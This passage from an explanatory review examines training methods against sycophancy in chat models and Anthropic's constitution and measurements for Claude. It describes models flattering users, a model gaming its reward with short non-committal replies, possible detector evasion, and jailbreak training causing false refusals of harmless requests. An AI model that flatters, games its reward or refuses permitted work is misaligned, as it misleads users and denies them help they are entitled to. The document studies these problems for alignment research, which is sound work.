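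Irpan and colleagues also used the method separately against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into granting harmful requests. Training Gemini to use the same words reduced the success rate of jailbreaks on one test from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent. But the share of harmless requests that Gemini answered, when those requests looked harmful, also fell from 98.1 to 73.1 per cent on one test. The researchers had included no examples to prevent false refusals and expect that adding some would help. Because this drop came from the jailbreak training, it doesn't show that reducing sycophancy makes a model refuse more.

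Consistency training could reduce warmth if a developer treated the user's feelings as an irrelevant cue. Chat models criticise sad or lonely users less, which is a good reason to train for consistency. But a kind reply to a grieving user should be worded differently from a reply to a cheerful one. The developer would have to keep the model's judgement the same while letting its tone change, and Irpan and colleagues did not test this.

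### Taking away the reward for agreement

If a biased reward makes a model more sycophantic, a developer can subtract points for agreement. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy:

corrected reward = reward − λ × A

A is 1 if the reply agrees with a user's false belief and 0 otherwise. The size of the penalty is

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative

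Here m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) over the starting model's agreeing replies, and m₀ is the same average over its other replies.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 30 per cent of the time, every agreeing reply scores 0.2 points more than every correction, and β is 10. Ordinary training would raise the share of agreeing replies to 76 per cent. A penalty of 0.2 points on each agreeing reply cancels that advantage, which keeps the share at 30 per cent but does not lower it. This changes the trained model less than any other way of preventing the increase, so it should preserve most of what the model learned from the reward.

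Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting an agreement score from the reward. Agreement is hard to detect in practice because it can be as subtle as leaving out an inconvenient fact. A model trained against an unreliable detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

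In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate reward. They gave a model evidence on a question, such as whether governments should introduce a basic income, while a user claiming to be a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate insisted on one answer. The evidence supported the user in half of the cases and contradicted them in the other half.

The reward had five parts. A reply gained points for staying close to what the model would say without pressure from the user, for following the evidence, and for taking a clear position when the evidence contradicted the user. On maths and physics questions, it also gained points for being correct. It lost points for hedging or repeating the user's opinion.

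On a separate test in which users suggested wrong answers, a kind of pressure absent from the training, sycophancy fell by about 16 percentage points in all five models. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 71.5 to 55 per cent. That is a large improvement, but every model was still sycophantic more than half the time.

When the researchers removed the penalty for hedging and agreement, the model's score for generic agreement rose from 0 to 0.29, while its other scores barely changed. This suggests that the other parts of the reward did not prevent generic agreement on their own. In an early run, the model also learned to exploit the reward by writing short, non-committal replies. These all scored about the same, so the training algorithm had no better reply to learn from. The researchers stopped this by giving no reward to replies under 60 words and strengthening the penalty for drifting from the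 starting model.

The results for social behaviour are less encouraging. On ELEPHANT, a test of how models respond to personal problems, the training reduced emotional validation and indirectness by 11 to 18 points. But the trained model accepted users' framing and endorsed their moral conduct as readily as before. Validation can include ordinary sympathy, so the model may have become less comforting without becoming much better at telling people they were wrong. The training also did not make it steadier on opinion questions when users described how much effort they had put into defending their view. The main experiments did not measure refusals or users' reactions.

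### Steering the model while it learns

Another approach works on the model's activations. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which resemble the steering vector that Kirk and colleagues used to make a model more or less friendly. Lambert explains that a developer can find one automatically from a plain description of a trait, such as "flatters the user and agrees with everything". The process compares the model's activations in two groups, one with the trait and one without:

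persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Each layer gives a different vector, and the developer keeps the one that changes the model's behaviour most. Subtracting this vector from a finished model's activations suppresses the trait. The developer can also measure how far the activations point in the vector's direction to check whether the model is becoming more sycophantic.

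In preventative steering, the developer adds the sycophancy vector during fine-tuning to keep the model from learning flattery from the training examples. Suppose the examples have a flattery level of 3, while the model's own replies have a level of 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the model's weights until its replies also reached 3. If the developer adds two units of the vector throughout training, the model already matches the examples' flattery, so training puts little pressure on the weights to change in that direction. When the developer removes the vector afterward, the model returns to a level of about 1 but keeps whatever else it learned.

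This could help a developer who wants to train a model on replies that users liked without teaching it the flattery in them. But it only prevents new sycophancy, so a model that already flatters people would continue to.

Steering can also reduce a model's general ability. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Character Training* that Chen and colleagues, among others, found lower scores on standard tests as steering became stronger. Preventative steering might avoid some of this loss, because the vector is no longer applied when people use the model.

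It's less clear whether the model would stay warm. Kirk and colleagues' vector for seeking relationships also raised sycophancy, so the two traits seem to overlap inside the model. A vector meant to prevent sycophancy might also stop the model from learning warmth. Lambert notes that developers can add and subtract vectors for several traits at once, so they could try to reduce sycophancy while protecting warmth. They would need to measure both, and check refusals separately.

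### Training a character from a description

Character training starts with a description of the whole personality a developer wants. Companies had used it for some time without publishing the details before Maiya and colleagues released the first open version. They trained small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to adopt 11 characters, including a loving one, a sarcastic one and a "flourishing" one that tells people hard truths for their own good.

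For each character, the researchers wrote roughly ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter." A larger model followed these statements while answering a set of prompts, and the small model answered the same prompts without them. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. Finally, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and they fine-tuned it on these.

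To test whether a character was more than superficial, the researchers had the original model write the first reply in a conversation and the trained model write the second. They then used a classifier to identify the character from the second reply. On a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier's score for Llama was 0.95 after the full training and 0.79 without the final stage. The trained models were also harder to talk out of their character than models that had only received a system prompt. That would matter for a companion meant to keep its boundaries, because users can argue with it for hours.

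The loving and flourishing characters show that a developer can choose between different kinds of kindness. The loving character's description includes "validating feelings", while the flourishing character is candid. Maiya and colleagues gave each model pairs of traits and observed which of each pair it chose to express. Both characters avoided traits such as arrogance, but the flourishing one was less likely to choose sycophancy and the loving one was gentler. These results are evidence about the models' preferred style, but they don't show how often the models corrected a user's mistake.

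Maiya and colleagues conclude that training these two characters did not reduce general ability, but their results are mixed on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Model | Original | Loving | Flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9% | 45.4% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7% | 47.4% | 47.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 46.6% | 44.5% |

Qwen lost about seven points with both the loving and the candid character, far more than the margin of error, so warmth alone is unlikely to explain the loss. Gemma's loving version improved slightly, so the drop in accuracy that Ibrahim and colleagues found when they made models warmer may depend on the model and the training method.

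The characters in this study refused to say where to buy steroids, but one example can't show whether refusals became more or less common overall. The study also had no human users, and the same model wrote the training answers and judged the trait test, so its judgments may have favoured its own version of each character.

The method works equally well for bad characters. Maiya and colleagues also used it to train a sycophantic assistant and a malicious one. A company could use it to produce a companion that begs users to stay.

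### What Anthropic wants from Claude

In January 2026, Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith. *Claude's Constitution* says that Claude should not flatter people, or encourage excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in their genuine interest. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to for "real positive value" and not out of compulsion.

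The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can write it for them. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it and, in the same reply, show that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The constitution also rules out white lies, such as claiming to love a gift, which would seem to exclude much of what a companion app says to please its users.

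Askell and Carlsmith also write that unhelpfulness is never automatically safe, and they criticise moralising, excessive warnings and refusals that cite very unlikely harms. They worry that training a model to follow even a cautious rule, such as always recommending professional help, could teach it that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

These are statements of intent, and Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) acknowledges that Claude's replies may not always live up to the constitution. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reports that Anthropic does use the constitution directly in training, to create synthetic data and rank replies. The constitution also calls Claude central to the company's commercial success, which gives Anthropic a reason to want people to keep using Claude.

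### How often Claude was sycophantic

For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic took a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12 per cent of the 38,000 but, by these figures, about a third of the sycophantic ones.

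In some of these, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, and in others it helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back, at 18 per cent compared with 9 per cent. Users pushed back most often about relationships. Anthropic thinks training Claude to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder for it to stay neutral under this pressure, but did not test that explanation.

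Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations with the same kinds of pressure, also about relationships. Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the constitution. The reward came from these grades, not from user feedback. To test the new models, Anthropic took real conversations that users had shared through the thumbs buttons, chose ones in which earlier models had been sycophantic, and had the new models continue them.

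On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other personal guidance. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were clingy, and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts were not clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. That reply seems kind and honest, although Anthropic did not measure warmth.

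Anthropic says it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data, because much else changed between the models. The choice of test conversations may also have exaggerated the improvement. If some of the failures came from Opus 4.6, a new model would probably do better on those conversations even if it were no better overall. The test was deliberately hard, so the result doesn't mean that the rate in ordinary relationship conversations fell from 25 to 12.5 per cent.

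These figures also don't show how Claude responds when someone declares love. The best published evidence on that is still INTIMA, which tested the older Claude Sonnet 4 before the current constitution appeared.

### Would users stay?

None of these studies measured whether people returned to the less sycophantic model, though there is some reason to expect that fewer would. The Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* describes a 2026 study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford. Participants trusted sycophantic replies more and said they were more likely to return to the sycophantic AI with similar questions. They also became more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise to the other person.

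People's stated intentions are weaker evidence than their behavior, but here they fit OpenAI employees' account of the GPT-4o update. Choosing the model version that retains more users could therefore undo training against flattery.

Some kinds of flattery may put people off, however. Mohsin and colleagues cite an experiment by Sun and Wang with 224 people. Participants found a model less authentic when it complimented them and changed its stance to match theirs, but they trusted a neutral model more when it changed its stance. A developer who removes the compliments but leaves the agreement might therefore make the model's sycophancy more persuasive.

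### Whose values should a model have?

A common objection to character training is that it lets a company impose its values on everyone who uses its model. In *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, Sibarium (2026) finds this objection especially awkward for Anthropic because Carlsmith and some other employees don't believe in objective moral truths. One of these employees, the safety researcher Nina Panickssery, has argued against building supposedly objective values into a model and thinks the model should help people do "whatever they'd want".

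Askell and Carlsmith reply in the constitution that by good values they mean care for people combined with practical wisdom, not a fixed set of correct values. The constitution also says Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and, by default, keep its opinions on issues such as abortion to itself. When Claude has to judge what is good for someone, it can draw on widely shared ideas, such as that flattery and isolation are harmful and that moralising is disrespectful.

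These replies make the imposition milder, but Anthropic still decides which ideas count as widely shared. Letting user feedback determine the model's character wouldn't avoid the problem, because the model would learn the preferences of the users who give the most feedback, including any taste for flattery. A published document at least lets people see what the company intended and object to it.

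The disagreement is sharpest when someone's immediate wishes conflict with what they might want after thinking it over. Suppose a lonely user asks Claude to say "I love you" every night. If "whatever they'd want" means whatever the user asks for, Claude should say it. If it means what the user would want after thinking it over, Panickssery's view is close to the one in the constitution, but Claude has to guess what that is, and the user may reasonably resent a wrong guess.
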